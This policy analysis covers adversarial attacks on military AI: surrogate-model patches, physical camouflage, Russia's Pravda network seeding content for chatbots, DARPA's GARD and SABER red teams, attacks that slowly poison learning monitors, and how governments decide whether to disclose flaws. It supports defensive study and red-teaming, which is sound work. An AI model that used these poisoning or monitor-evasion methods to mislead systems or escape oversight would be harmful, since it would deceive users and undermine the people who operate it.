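Red's most reliable attacks need a copy of a model that Blue is hiding. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simple model that labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who built a surrogate using different training data and the wrong architecture reduced it to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. This result doesn't fit well with the study's conclusion that "high knowledge requirements" make attacks infeasible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures may be so uniform that the surrogate came out very similar to the target, which might not happen with battlefield pictures.

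It is still unclear whether these attacks work outdoors. RAND, like Woo and Lee, gave the attacker the model, so neither outdoor test shows how well a pattern made without it would work. A real attacker would also need to know about the camera and its resolution, whether Blue resizes the pictures before analysing them, which other sensors Blue uses, and whether Blue has changed the model since Red last captured a drone.

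Red must also find out whether its pattern works. Researchers can read the model's score after every attempt, but Red sees only whether Blue's artillery fires. If the artillery doesn't fire, the pattern may have worked, or Blue may be short of shells.

Breaking into Blue's network could solve many of these problems. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* judges that, for an attacker with network access, cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. But an intruder in Blue's network may have more destructive options than fooling a model, and an intrusion early in a crisis can itself raise the danger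 of war.

Attackers can get access to an AI system much more easily when it is sold commercially. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, studied an antivirus product from Cylance that used a learned model to judge whether files were malicious. The model accepted many malicious files as safe after the researchers added harmless text from another program. Cylance confirmed the flaw and issued a fix, but disputed how far the flaw reached. This was a demonstration by researchers, not a known attack by a criminal or a state. Still, an army that buys commercial AI should expect that its opponents can study the same product.

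Secrecy therefore helps Blue only to some extent. Zhang and colleagues advise prioritizing the protection of model parameters and training data. They also tried a precaution in which Blue splits its data, trains several models and keeps the spares in case someone steals the one in use. With a third of the data each, the models were weaker, which made Blue more vulnerable to an attacker without inside knowledge, the kind it was most likely to face. Under such an attack, they scored 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data.

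If Red's secrecy keeps Blue from getting a copy of Red's model, Blue's attack programme could produce solid evidence of weaknesses in Blue's own systems but leave Blue only hoping that Red's systems share them.

### Cardboard boxes, tyres and striped trucks

The attacker needs much less knowledge if it makes itself look unlike anything in the training pictures. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a trial in DARPA's Squad X programme, which was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

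The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official, who told it to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. Root had no obvious reason to invent a failure at his own agency, but it is one person's account. Scharre cautioned that the trial didn't show what AI could do by 2023. The Marines didn't need access to the system's gradients, but they may have had a good idea of what it had learned, since Marines had spent six days training it.

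Evidence from the war in Ukraine shows more clearly what armies have tried than what has worked. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes photographs from 2026 of Russian military trucks with black-and-white stripes, which appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply routes. Experts told the broadcaster that the stripes were meant to disrupt the drones' recognition software. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said they make a truck look unlike the pictures used to train the software. He said Ukraine could retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but Russia could then change the paint. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared.

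The photographs show that the paint exists, but its purpose is an inference, and nobody outside the two armies can easily judge its effect. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting continuously but wouldn't give specifics. He also said that a human always authorizes a strike. That would limit what the paint can achieve, because the stripes make a truck easier for people to spot, as Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* points out. The paint may not affect thermal cameras at all.

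Even good records might not settle the matter. The stripes resemble the dazzle paint on ships in the First World War, and Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) gives the British Admiralty's figures from 1918. The enemy attacked painted ships on 1.47 percent of sailings and unpainted ones on 1.12 percent, which suggests the paint did harm. But when torpedoes hit, 43 percent of painted ships sank, compared with 54 percent of unpainted ones, which suggests it helped.

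The evidence is somewhat better for a cruder trick, laying tyres on an aircraft's wings. Photographs showed Russia doing this in 2023. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres make it difficult for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She was in a position to know, but she was describing models in general and didn't claim that a missile had missed. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. RAND's study left out decoys like these, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to them.

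### The Pravda network and chatbots

An attacker can try to mislead the large language model (LLM) behind a chatbot by publishing text on the web, without access to the model or the computers that train it. The clearest apparent attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. The group called this "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers described the intent only as "potential".

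NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating them in two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim but flagged it as false.

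Almost all of the citations came in answers to very specific questions that few reliable sources covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was "data voids", topics with little credible material, rather than manipulation. But both explanations could be true, because a network can fill a void deliberately. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially, and they describe their small study as preliminary. It is good evidence that the effect on ordinary users was small in spring 2025, but little evidence of what the network's operators wanted.

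It is also unclear whether the network corrupted any model. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot looks up before it answers. The chatbots in the 2025 audit could search the web, so a false answer might have come from a page they had just found.

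Obscure questions are the main worry for an armed force, because an intelligence analyst might ask every day about little-known places and units that the public rarely asks about, such as a particular laboratory in Armenia. If Blue's analysts use a system that searches the open web, they will run into data voids much more often than the public does, and Red can guess some of their questions in advance.

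### Hardening against ordinary deception

Red doesn't need a leak from Blue's laboratory to think of simple tricks like the tyres, stripes and cardboard box in these cases. Much of the danger to Blue's vehicle model therefore exists whether or not Blue develops computed patterns, which weakens the claim that Blue must harden its model *because* it develops attacks.

Hardening also has to cover ordinary deception. Adversarial training usually prepares a model for small changes to many pixels, but a net over a truck or a fir tree in front of a Marine changes the image far more. Blue would also need training pictures of vehicles covered with nets, tyres or unusual paint, and new pictures whenever Red changes its methods. Retraining against a trick that Blue has seen is fairly easy, as RAND's radar test showed.

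Other sensors would help too, but a majority vote among them can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded its record of her movement each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that tracks every object it detects, even when it can't classify the object.

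People see through many of these tricks at once, but in RAND's scenario they review only what the AI reports. Such a reviewer can reject a painted outline of an aircraft and will never see the striped truck that the model missed. Blue could have analysts check a random sample of the pictures in which the model found nothing. If they look at 1 percent of those pictures and the truck appears in 50 of them, the chance that an analyst gets to see it is

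1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

With 300 pictures it rises to about 95 percent. The check takes a lot of an analyst's time, most of it spent looking at empty fields, but Blue needs only one such picture to learn that Red has a new trick and to start retraining.

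## Using one's own attacks to harden one's own systems

Blue can learn how its vehicle model fails before Red's next attack by having its own red team try to fool the model, and can then repair the weaknesses the team finds. This puts the learning claim into practice. Whether it makes Blue safer depends on how Blue runs the tests and what happens to the results.

### One round of attack and repair

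The red team first has to decide what kind of opponent to imitate. If it assumes that Red has captured a drone, it can compute a pattern directly from Blue's model. If it assumes that Red has only seen the drones overhead, it has to work with a surrogate model. Assuming a captured drone exposes more flaws but can make the danger look greater than it is. DARPA writes in its call for proposals for SABER that earlier research gives a large upper bound on what attacks can do but leaves open whether they reach it in practice. Blue should probably test both assumptions, because the difference between the results shows how much protection it gets from keeping the model secret.

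The team then builds an attack within the limits that Red would face. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of object detection from the air, sets out realistic limits. The patch has to lie on the object itself, and a single design has to work everywhere, since Red can't repaint a tank for every photograph. *ARMOR* favours smooth patterns because a low-resolution camera would blur fine detail. It also computes the patch over many sizes, angles and light conditions so that the patch doesn't depend on one view.

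Next, the team puts the pattern on real vehicles and measures how much it reduces both the model's detection rate and the mission's chance of finding the target. Suppose Blue's model detects a plain tank on 90 percent of passes and a patterned one on 60 percent. If the drone passes three times and one detection is enough, Blue finds the plain tank with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 and the patterned tank with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The pattern lowers the detection rate per pass by 30 percentage points but the chance of finding the tank by only about 6. The passes won't be fully independent, so the true reduction in the chance of finding the tank is likely to be between 6 and 30 points.

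Blue then chooses a remedy, such as the three-stage training that *ARMOR* describes. The first stage trains the detector normally. The second blacks out the backgrounds and places random patches on the objects, so that the model has to recognize partly covered vehicles. The final, hybrid stage removes shortcuts the model may have learned from the black backgrounds, such as treating anything not black as an object. Because the patches are random, Blue doesn't need a computed attack for this training, only for testing whether it worked.

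The red team therefore attacks again, knowing exactly how Blue retrained the model. Many researchers have published defences that stopped known attacks but failed against adapted ones, and Blue will repeat their mistake if the red team only reuses the old pattern. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches that avoid heavy computation and allow a quick, approximate first test, but they can't adapt to Blue's retrained model. Blue can stop once another round would cost more than the damage it would prevent, and start again when it buys new cameras or Red changes its paint.

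### GARD and the tools for testing defences

DARPA paid for much research of this kind through a programme called *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD). In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for work on theory, defensive algorithms and ways to evaluate them. It wanted defences that would hold against broad categories of attack. In the programme summary, DARPA complained that evaluations often relied on simplistic measures with little relevance to security.

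GARD's most visible results are the tools that researchers from IBM, MITRE, Google Research, the University of Chicago and the company Two Six Technologies built and DARPA (2021) released to the public. They include Armory, a virtual testbed for running repeatable tests of a defence. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which covers evasion, inference and model theft, and GARD also used a public dataset of physical patch attacks. Bruce Draper, then the programme's manager, said the goal was to help researchers avoid common mistakes that weaken their defences.

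DARPA doesn't seem to have published a final assessment of GARD. The closest thing to one is a comment by DARPA's Matt Turek, who told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise. Turek was judging his own agency's programme, and "state-of-the-art" describes how the defences compare with others without indicating how often they work.

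DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek said in ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) that the office could adapt them for military use, while the public versions would "raise defenses broadly". Red's engineers can also download the public versions.

GARD apparently also funded research on attacks, which people who build defences need for testing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), a paper on attacks, credits DARPA funding under the same number as GARD's call for proposals.

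The Pentagon also needed people who could attack its own systems. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), writing on behalf of a working group from defence and intelligence agencies, complained that nobody had sufficiently studied how to evaluate the security of AI models, or which defences address which risks. Bastian, a co-author who later managed SABER, then worked at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The center formed a red team around 2021 and became part of the Chief Digital and AI Office the following year. Little about the team's work is public. The team evidently didn't meet the whole need, since Bastian told prospective SABER contractors in 2025 that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist", referring to tests of complete systems under field conditions.

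### SABER's red team

SABER is meant to fill that gap. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said he wanted to build a red team that would serve as an example and lead to similar work across the Defense Department. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said people had concentrated too much on the AI model itself. His briefing marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with a drone's AI. For example, an attacker could stage scenes that end up in the training data or corrupt the feed between sensor and computer.

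Contractors develop the attacks, a government team carries them out, and other DARPA and government researchers supply the systems under attack. The programme has two exercises:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **System under attack** | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| **Likely sensors** | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, thermal |
| **What the red team tries to do** | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance and strike missions fail |
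| **Programme months** | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

The red team begins without passwords, planted backdoors or a copy of the model. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the organizers will then vary the team's access to the model between white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box", which presumably means that the team can't query the model. The team may hack into the vehicle to steal the model's parameters or corrupt the sensor data. It may not simply take over the steering, because DARPA would learn nothing about the AI that way.

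DARPA scores the team with the formula

*R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)*

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights *θ* add up to 1. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, and the team uses only existing tools in the first. DARPA wants *R* to be 40 percent higher than in that first experiment by the end of the exercise.

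An attack can score better without doing more damage. In an invented example, performance has a weight of one half, and time and cost have a quarter each. In the first experiment, the team slows the vehicle from 20 to 16 kilometres an hour, so *P* is 0.8, and *T* and *C* are both 0.6. That makes *R* about 1.43, and the target is 2.0. The team can reach the target by slowing the vehicle to 8 kilometres an hour with *T* and *C* unchanged, or by keeping it at 16 and reducing *T* and *C* to 0.2 each. It matters to a commander that an attack is cheap and quick, but Blue needs to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately to know what to repair.

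The programme started later than DARPA had planned. The FAQ gave November 2025 as the likely start, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported BAE's $3.9 million contract in February 2026. HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029* shows that Lockheed Martin received one worth up to $4.7 million in the same month. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May. The first two experiments on the ground vehicle were due in June and August 2026 if the 24 months began in February, but the first was due in September if they began in May.

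As of October 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. It may never publish the most useful ones, because much of the work is secret and the contractors need its approval to publish anything. As far as the public knows, the risks to these systems in the field are still as uncertain as DARPA said they were when it announced the programme.

### Why a finding seldom becomes a clean patch

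Suppose the red team reports that its pattern hides tanks from Blue's drones. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) explains why Blue can seldom expect a simple patch.

The available fixes are partial and expensive. Lohn and Hoffman cite the winning model in a competition to protect image models against subtle noise. The model's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, it needed extra training on more than a billion images, and the same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. Hardened models have improved since 2022, but they still fail often. Even when retraining would work, the owner may decide against it. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, and left it unfixed because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

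Fixing one vulnerability can also create another, so it is sometimes best not to install a patch. Lohn and Hoffman suggest that a defence against patterns that hide tanks might make it easier to trick the system into detecting tanks where there are none. Blue would then miss fewer chances to fire but waste more shells or hit more buses.

Different users' copies of a model may also have different flaws. If each of Blue's brigades trains the vehicle model further on photographs from its own sector, a pattern might fool one brigade's version but not another's. Blue would have to test every version to find out which brigades are at risk and whether a repair worked. With ordinary software, it could look up which version each brigade had installed.

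Some findings may need no repair. Like the RAND study, Lohn and Hoffman point out that a pattern on a vehicle can fail if a single frame reveals the vehicle. They call published attacks on learned models rather unreliable and more useful as warnings than as weapons. They advise putting more effort into measures outside the model, and expect users to take on much of the work that software makers used to do.

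### Protection around the model

If Blue can't stop its model from making mistakes, it can try to make them less harmful, for example by adding a different type of sensor. Suppose a painted pattern hides a tank from Blue's ordinary camera on 80 percent of passes, while a thermal camera, which the paint doesn't affect, misses 20 percent of tanks. If the errors are independent and Blue follows up whatever either camera reports, it misses the tank on only 16 percent of passes (0.8 × 0.2). But the second camera also adds false alarms. If the ordinary camera raises one in 1 percent of empty scenes and the thermal camera in 4 percent, the pair raises one in about 5 percent. Blue's analysts then have about five times as many false alarms to check as with the ordinary camera alone, and Blue has to pay for the second sensor and carry its weight. SABER should show how well this protection works under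 attack, because DARPA has told the program's red team to consider effects on several sensors.

Controlling data sources protects against poisoning. Shipp and colleagues advise keeping track of where data and labels came from and who has handled them. Blue then has to keep those records and do without material it can't trace. With language models, the Pentagon has instead accepted data it can't fully trace. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* explains that it is adopting commercial models, which learn partly from public data, through a platform called GenAI.mil. Even when records prove that Blue's own drone took a photograph, Red may have painted a star on the tank beforehand to poison the data.

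Blue can monitor the running system for anomalies, such as a sudden drop in reported tanks in a sector where intercepted radio traffic suggests plenty of armour. Someone has to investigate every alarm, and the monitor can itself become a target. Shipp and colleagues mention "boiling frog" attacks on monitors that keep learning from live data, in which the attacker changes the data so gradually that each step looks normal. Blue could stop the monitor from learning, but then every change of season might trigger false alarms.

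Limiting what a system may do alone slows it down. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA test at Fort Knox in which four ground vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a human had to approve any shot. The delay is sometimes acceptable. In an exercise in Morocco, American soldiers used an AI platform to reach a decision in three minutes, with a human still approving the strike (CBS News, 2026). An officer said the decision might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. But three minutes would be far too long against an incoming missile. Human approval also doesn't help find tanks that the model has missed.

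The last resort is a fallback that works without the model. Lohn and Hoffman recommend investing in alternatives that perform less well but are highly secure. Blue might keep analysts who can search photographs by eye, though it would have to train and pay them for a job it hopes not to need. The fallback must also survive whatever disabled the main system. This is difficult for SABER's drone, whose developers are adding AI so that it can finish a mission after the enemy jams its link to the pilot. If Red fools the AI as well, Blue can't hand control back to the pilot, because the link is already gone. The drone might still be able to fly home, but it would have to abandon the mission.

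### Whether hardening requires an attack programme

Blue can't tell how well it has hardened its model without attacking it. *ImageNet-Patch* says the only way to assess a model's resistance to adversarial patches is to generate some and try them on it. Lohn and Hoffman likewise note that a security team can often detect a flaw in ordinary software without exploiting it, but will more often need a working attack to test a learned model. Blue can attack its own model without any plan to attack Red's. A defensive red team can inspect the internals of the model it is testing, which few offensive teams can do, and it can start with GARD's free tools.

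Public research alone probably won't be enough to harden military AI. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry's red teams were working on language models and other generative AI, not on the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems. In 2026 DARPA announced AI Forge, a programme to fund research on robustness and two related subjects. DARPA (2026) said it would concentrate on needs unique to national security and avoid duplicating commercial work. Both points are reasons for a government to fund defensive research, which it can do without an offensive programme.

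An offensive programme might still improve hardening further. Engineers who try to fool Red's actual drones will learn which tricks survive rain, distance and poor information, and they may come to understand how Red's engineers think. An armed force may also find it easier to get money for a weapon than for a test. But no public comparison seems to show how much any of this improves hardening. Attack work can therefore help defence, but a purely defensive red team can do the part that is indispensable.

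A state that sets up a red team purely to protect its own AI may also build much of what it needs to attack someone else's. When an applicant asked DARPA whether SABER would accept means of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". DARPA also intends to share the results with US Cyber Command, among others, which conducts offensive operations as well as defending networks.

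### From a finding to a repair

An attack programme makes Blue safer only if someone acts on what it finds. SABER carries out the attack half of the red-team cycle and leaves the repair to others. DARPA told applicants that the programme "is not interested in defense" and that making the tested systems more robust was out of scope, although the red team would share feedback with the systems' operators. In its announcement, Kitware promises techniques to protect against attacks, but the details it gives are about building attacks and evaluating systems.

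Secrecy can keep the feedback from reaching the people who need it. Anyone who takes part in SABER's exercises needs at least a Secret clearance, and a programmer without one may not be allowed to read why the vehicle slowed down. DARPA also excludes techniques classified higher than Secret, so if Blue's best attack on Red's drones is classified higher, a programme like SABER couldn't try it on Blue's own drones. Applicants can still cite experience at higher levels, so they can bring skills from that work even if they can't bring the techniques. A government may also deliberately withhold a finding to keep an attack useful.

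System owners have to fund repairs separately, because the three known SABER contracts, worth up to $12.6 million in total, pay for finding flaws. In *The 3 major security threats to AI*, Strout (2019) reported an estimate by Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, that less than 1 percent of AI development money went to addressing such vulnerabilities. The estimate is old and is weak evidence of current spending.

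A red team's findings can also arrive late. One applicant, in a question to DARPA, described RACER, a programme that developed off-road driving software, as the ground system under attack, and DARPA didn't correct this in its answer. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reported in January that RACER was wrapping up after its final tests in late 2025, and DARPA advertised the technology as ready for transition. BAE and Lockheed Martin received their SABER contracts in February. If RACER's software is the target, its developers may have moved on by the time the red team reports, and companies may already have put versions of it into farm and mining machines.

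Suppose, with invented numbers, that Blue's red team finds a given flaw with probability 0.8, that the finding then reaches the model's owner with probability 0.6, that someone pays for a repair with probability 0.5, and that the repair works with probability 0.5. The chance that Blue ends up safer is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

or 12 percent. A perfect red team would raise it only to 15 percent, while guaranteed money for repairs would double it to 24.

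## Keeping a flaw secret or fixing it

A government may choose not to repair a flaw even when it has the money, because the repair could deprive it of a way to attack an enemy. Officials call this choice an equities decision. They have far more experience making it for ordinary software than for machine-learning models.

### How governments decide about software

Suppose Blue's intelligence service finds a flaw in an operating system that runs on computers in both countries. If it tells the maker, the maker can write a patch, but the patch will go to every customer, including Red's ministries. If the service keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy on Red, while Blue's own hospitals and banks stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

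Several US government agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The process dates from the Obama administration, but the White House first explained it publicly in November 2017, when it released an unclassified charter. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about attackers using classified hacking tools that the government had lost. Under the charter, the agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and what harm they could do with it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. They also consider the effect on American companies and on relations with allies.

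In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), an official says the government has given up "some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. Outsiders can't check this claim. Herr, Schneier and Morris note in *Taking Stock* (2017), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, that the public knows little about which flaws the government holds, or how many.

The case for secrecy is strongest when "nobody but us" can exploit the flaw, a phrase associated with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones. A flaw might qualify if exploiting it takes rare mathematical skill, enormous computing power or access that no rival has. Herr and colleagues mention the common belief that the NSA relies heavily on mathematics to find flaws. If so, its collection may contain unusually many weaknesses in encryption. But the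 agency has to guess what its rivals can do, and they may improve. Among attacks on AI, the backdoor with a secret key comes closest to a "nobody but us" flaw. The pattern on Blue's turret is at the other extreme, because anyone with a camera can copy it.

### EternalBlue

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, its exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, for more than five years before losing control of it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many computer owners hadn't installed it, and the WannaCry attack in May and the NotPetya attack in June spread through their machines. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) treats the two attacks as a reminder that criminals and hostile states can exploit the same unpatched flaws that the US government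 uses.

Rivals could get EternalBlue from the Shadow Brokers' release without matching the NSA's skill. Herr and colleagues examined five serious flaws in that release and found that only one had previously appeared in someone else's attacks and been patched. They caution against drawing much from such a small sample, since nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its collection the sample represents. But the leak does show that a flaw can be stolen from an agency even when the agency is right that nobody else has found it.

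Microsoft's customers had about two months between the patch and WannaCry, and for many that wasn't enough time to install it. A government that plans to keep a flaw secret until it leaks, and only then tell the maker, is relying on millions of people to install a patch quickly.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Theft is hard to predict, so the debate about secrecy has concentrated on rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that one party already knows. Two studies published in 2017 gave very different estimates:

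| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws studied** | More than 200 that one private group had learned to exploit | 2,679 reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of them serious |
| **What counted as rediscovery** | Someone else made the flaw public | A second, independent party reported the flaw |
| **Result** | 5.7% in a year, 0.87% in 90 days | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

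Ablon and Bogart's RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), uses data from an organization they call Busby, whose exploits are the kind a government might buy or build. The exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of how long an exploit would last, including the type of flaw and the operating system. That is a problem for officials who have to judge flaws one at a time, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a pattern.

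The Harvard team counted duplicates in software makers' records of reported flaws. If ten flaws were on file and a second party had independently reported one of them, the rate was 10 percent. The first version of the study, from July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The team then checked the Chrome records by hand and found that Google's automatic testing software had generated some of the duplicates, while others were repeat reports from the same person. The corrected version, with lower figures, appeared in October.

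Herr and colleagues also removed a claim they had made in July, when they combined their rediscovery rates with an outside estimate of how many flaws the NSA held. They had suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws attackers were caught using each year might be ones the government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. They later described this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that government-held flaws may differ from the ones in their data.

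The Harvard method probably misses many rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, so the count effectively stops then, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. Some reported rediscoveries are also missing from the records. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. But some people report the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards, which inflates the count.

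RAND's sample is closer to what a state would keep, but it comes from a single group. It also measures how often a privately held flaw becomes public, while Blue wants to know how often Red secretly finds what Blue has found. Ablon and Bogart say the overlap between rival states could be higher, because they may look for similar flaws in similar ways, or lower, because a state that already has a few flaws in a product may stop looking for more. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the same criticism, but adds that if the figures match the experience of intelligence agencies, the benefits of prompt disclosure are relatively small. Herr drew the opposite conclusion from his own numbers, telling CyberScoop that governments should keep fewer flaws or examine the ones they keep more aggressively.

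Neither study covers learned models, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for them. Asking whether Red will find "the same flaw" is also less useful for these models. Red is unlikely to compute Blue's exact pattern, but any other pattern that hides a tank from Blue's drones will work just as well. Red may therefore find an equivalent attack easily, even if exact rediscovery is rare.

### What changes with a learned model

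With a learned model, Blue can often avoid the choice between attack and defence. If its engineers find a pattern that fools both sides' vehicle-recognition models, they can train their own model to resist it and tell nobody outside the project. Red's model stays vulnerable, so Blue keeps the attack while reducing its own exposure. It couldn't do both by reporting a flaw in an operating system that both sides use.

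This works only if Blue controls the repair. If both sides build on the same open model or buy from the same supplier, a repair to the shared part may also reach Red. Even a private repair can reveal the flaw. Red might capture one drone from before the retraining and one from after, then look for patterns that fool only the older model.

Blue can retrain a model privately, but retraining usually doesn't remove the flaw, whereas a software patch usually does. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security experts, lawyers and officials, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) expect that some organizations will keep running AI systems with known flaws and try to limit the damage. They add that a flaw may disappear by itself when the owner retrains the model on new data. Blue could therefore spend resources removing a weakness that its next routine update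 would have removed anyway, or hold on to an attack that Red's next update makes useless.

It's also harder to know whom to tell. A flaw in ordinary software can be reported to the software's maker, but Blue's vehicle model might have come from a contractor who adapted an open model, and each brigade might have trained its copy further. CSET, which published Lohn and Hoffman's study, recommends informing the people who use a model and manage its security, as well as the vendor. It also wants disclosures to include a working attack more often, since a learned model is hard to test without one. This is sensible advice for a company, but an armed force that followed it would give a usable weapon to every brigade, ally and contractor with a copy of the model.

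Many vendors aren't ready to receive such a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that addressed attacks on models, 80 percent accepted reports of altered inputs like the turret pattern, 71 percent of prompt injection and 27 percent of jailbreaks.

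Deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or fix it is hard partly because experts disagree on what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses confuse a face-recognition system, who could be attacking it or just shading their eyes from the sun. An equities board could not rule on every object that confuses a vehicle model because there would be too many.

### When hardening pays

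A calculation with invented numbers shows how secrecy affects the decision. Suppose a successful attack on Blue's vehicle model would cost Blue 300. The attack works with probability 0.9 now and would work with probability 0.5 after hardening, which costs 20. Let *r* be the chance that Red both gets the attack and uses it. (In the earlier formula for hardening, *r* stood for the share of damage prevented.) Hardening pays if

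*r* × 300 × (0.9 − 0.5) > 20

which means that *r* must exceed 20/120, or about 17 percent.

Suppose that hardening also carries a 30 percent risk of revealing the attack to Red, and that Blue values the attack at 100. This adds 30 to the expected loss from hardening, bringing the total to 50 and the threshold to 50/120, or about 42 percent. If *r* is 30 percent, Blue should harden its model only if it can do so privately.

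With the same numbers, if a shared supplier makes the same partial repair to both sides' models, the attack's chance of success against Red also falls by four-ninths, and its value falls by roughly the same fraction. A patch for ordinary software, by comparison, is assumed to stop the attack completely and to reach everyone.

| | Attack's success on Blue after the repair | Expected loss of attack value | Chance *r* above which the repair pays |
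|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue hardens its own model privately** | 0.5 | 0 | 17% |
| **Hardening might reveal the attack** | 0.5 | 30 | 42% |
| **A supplier repairs both sides' models** | 0.5 | 44 | 54% |
| **A maker patches ordinary software** | 0 | 100 | 44% |

With these figures, private hardening is easier to justify than a software patch, even though it leaves more than half the danger. A partial repair combined with a shared supplier is the least attractive case, because Blue gives up much of its attack without getting full protection. If private hardening reduced the attack's success only to 0.7, it would be harder to justify, because its threshold would double to 33 percent.

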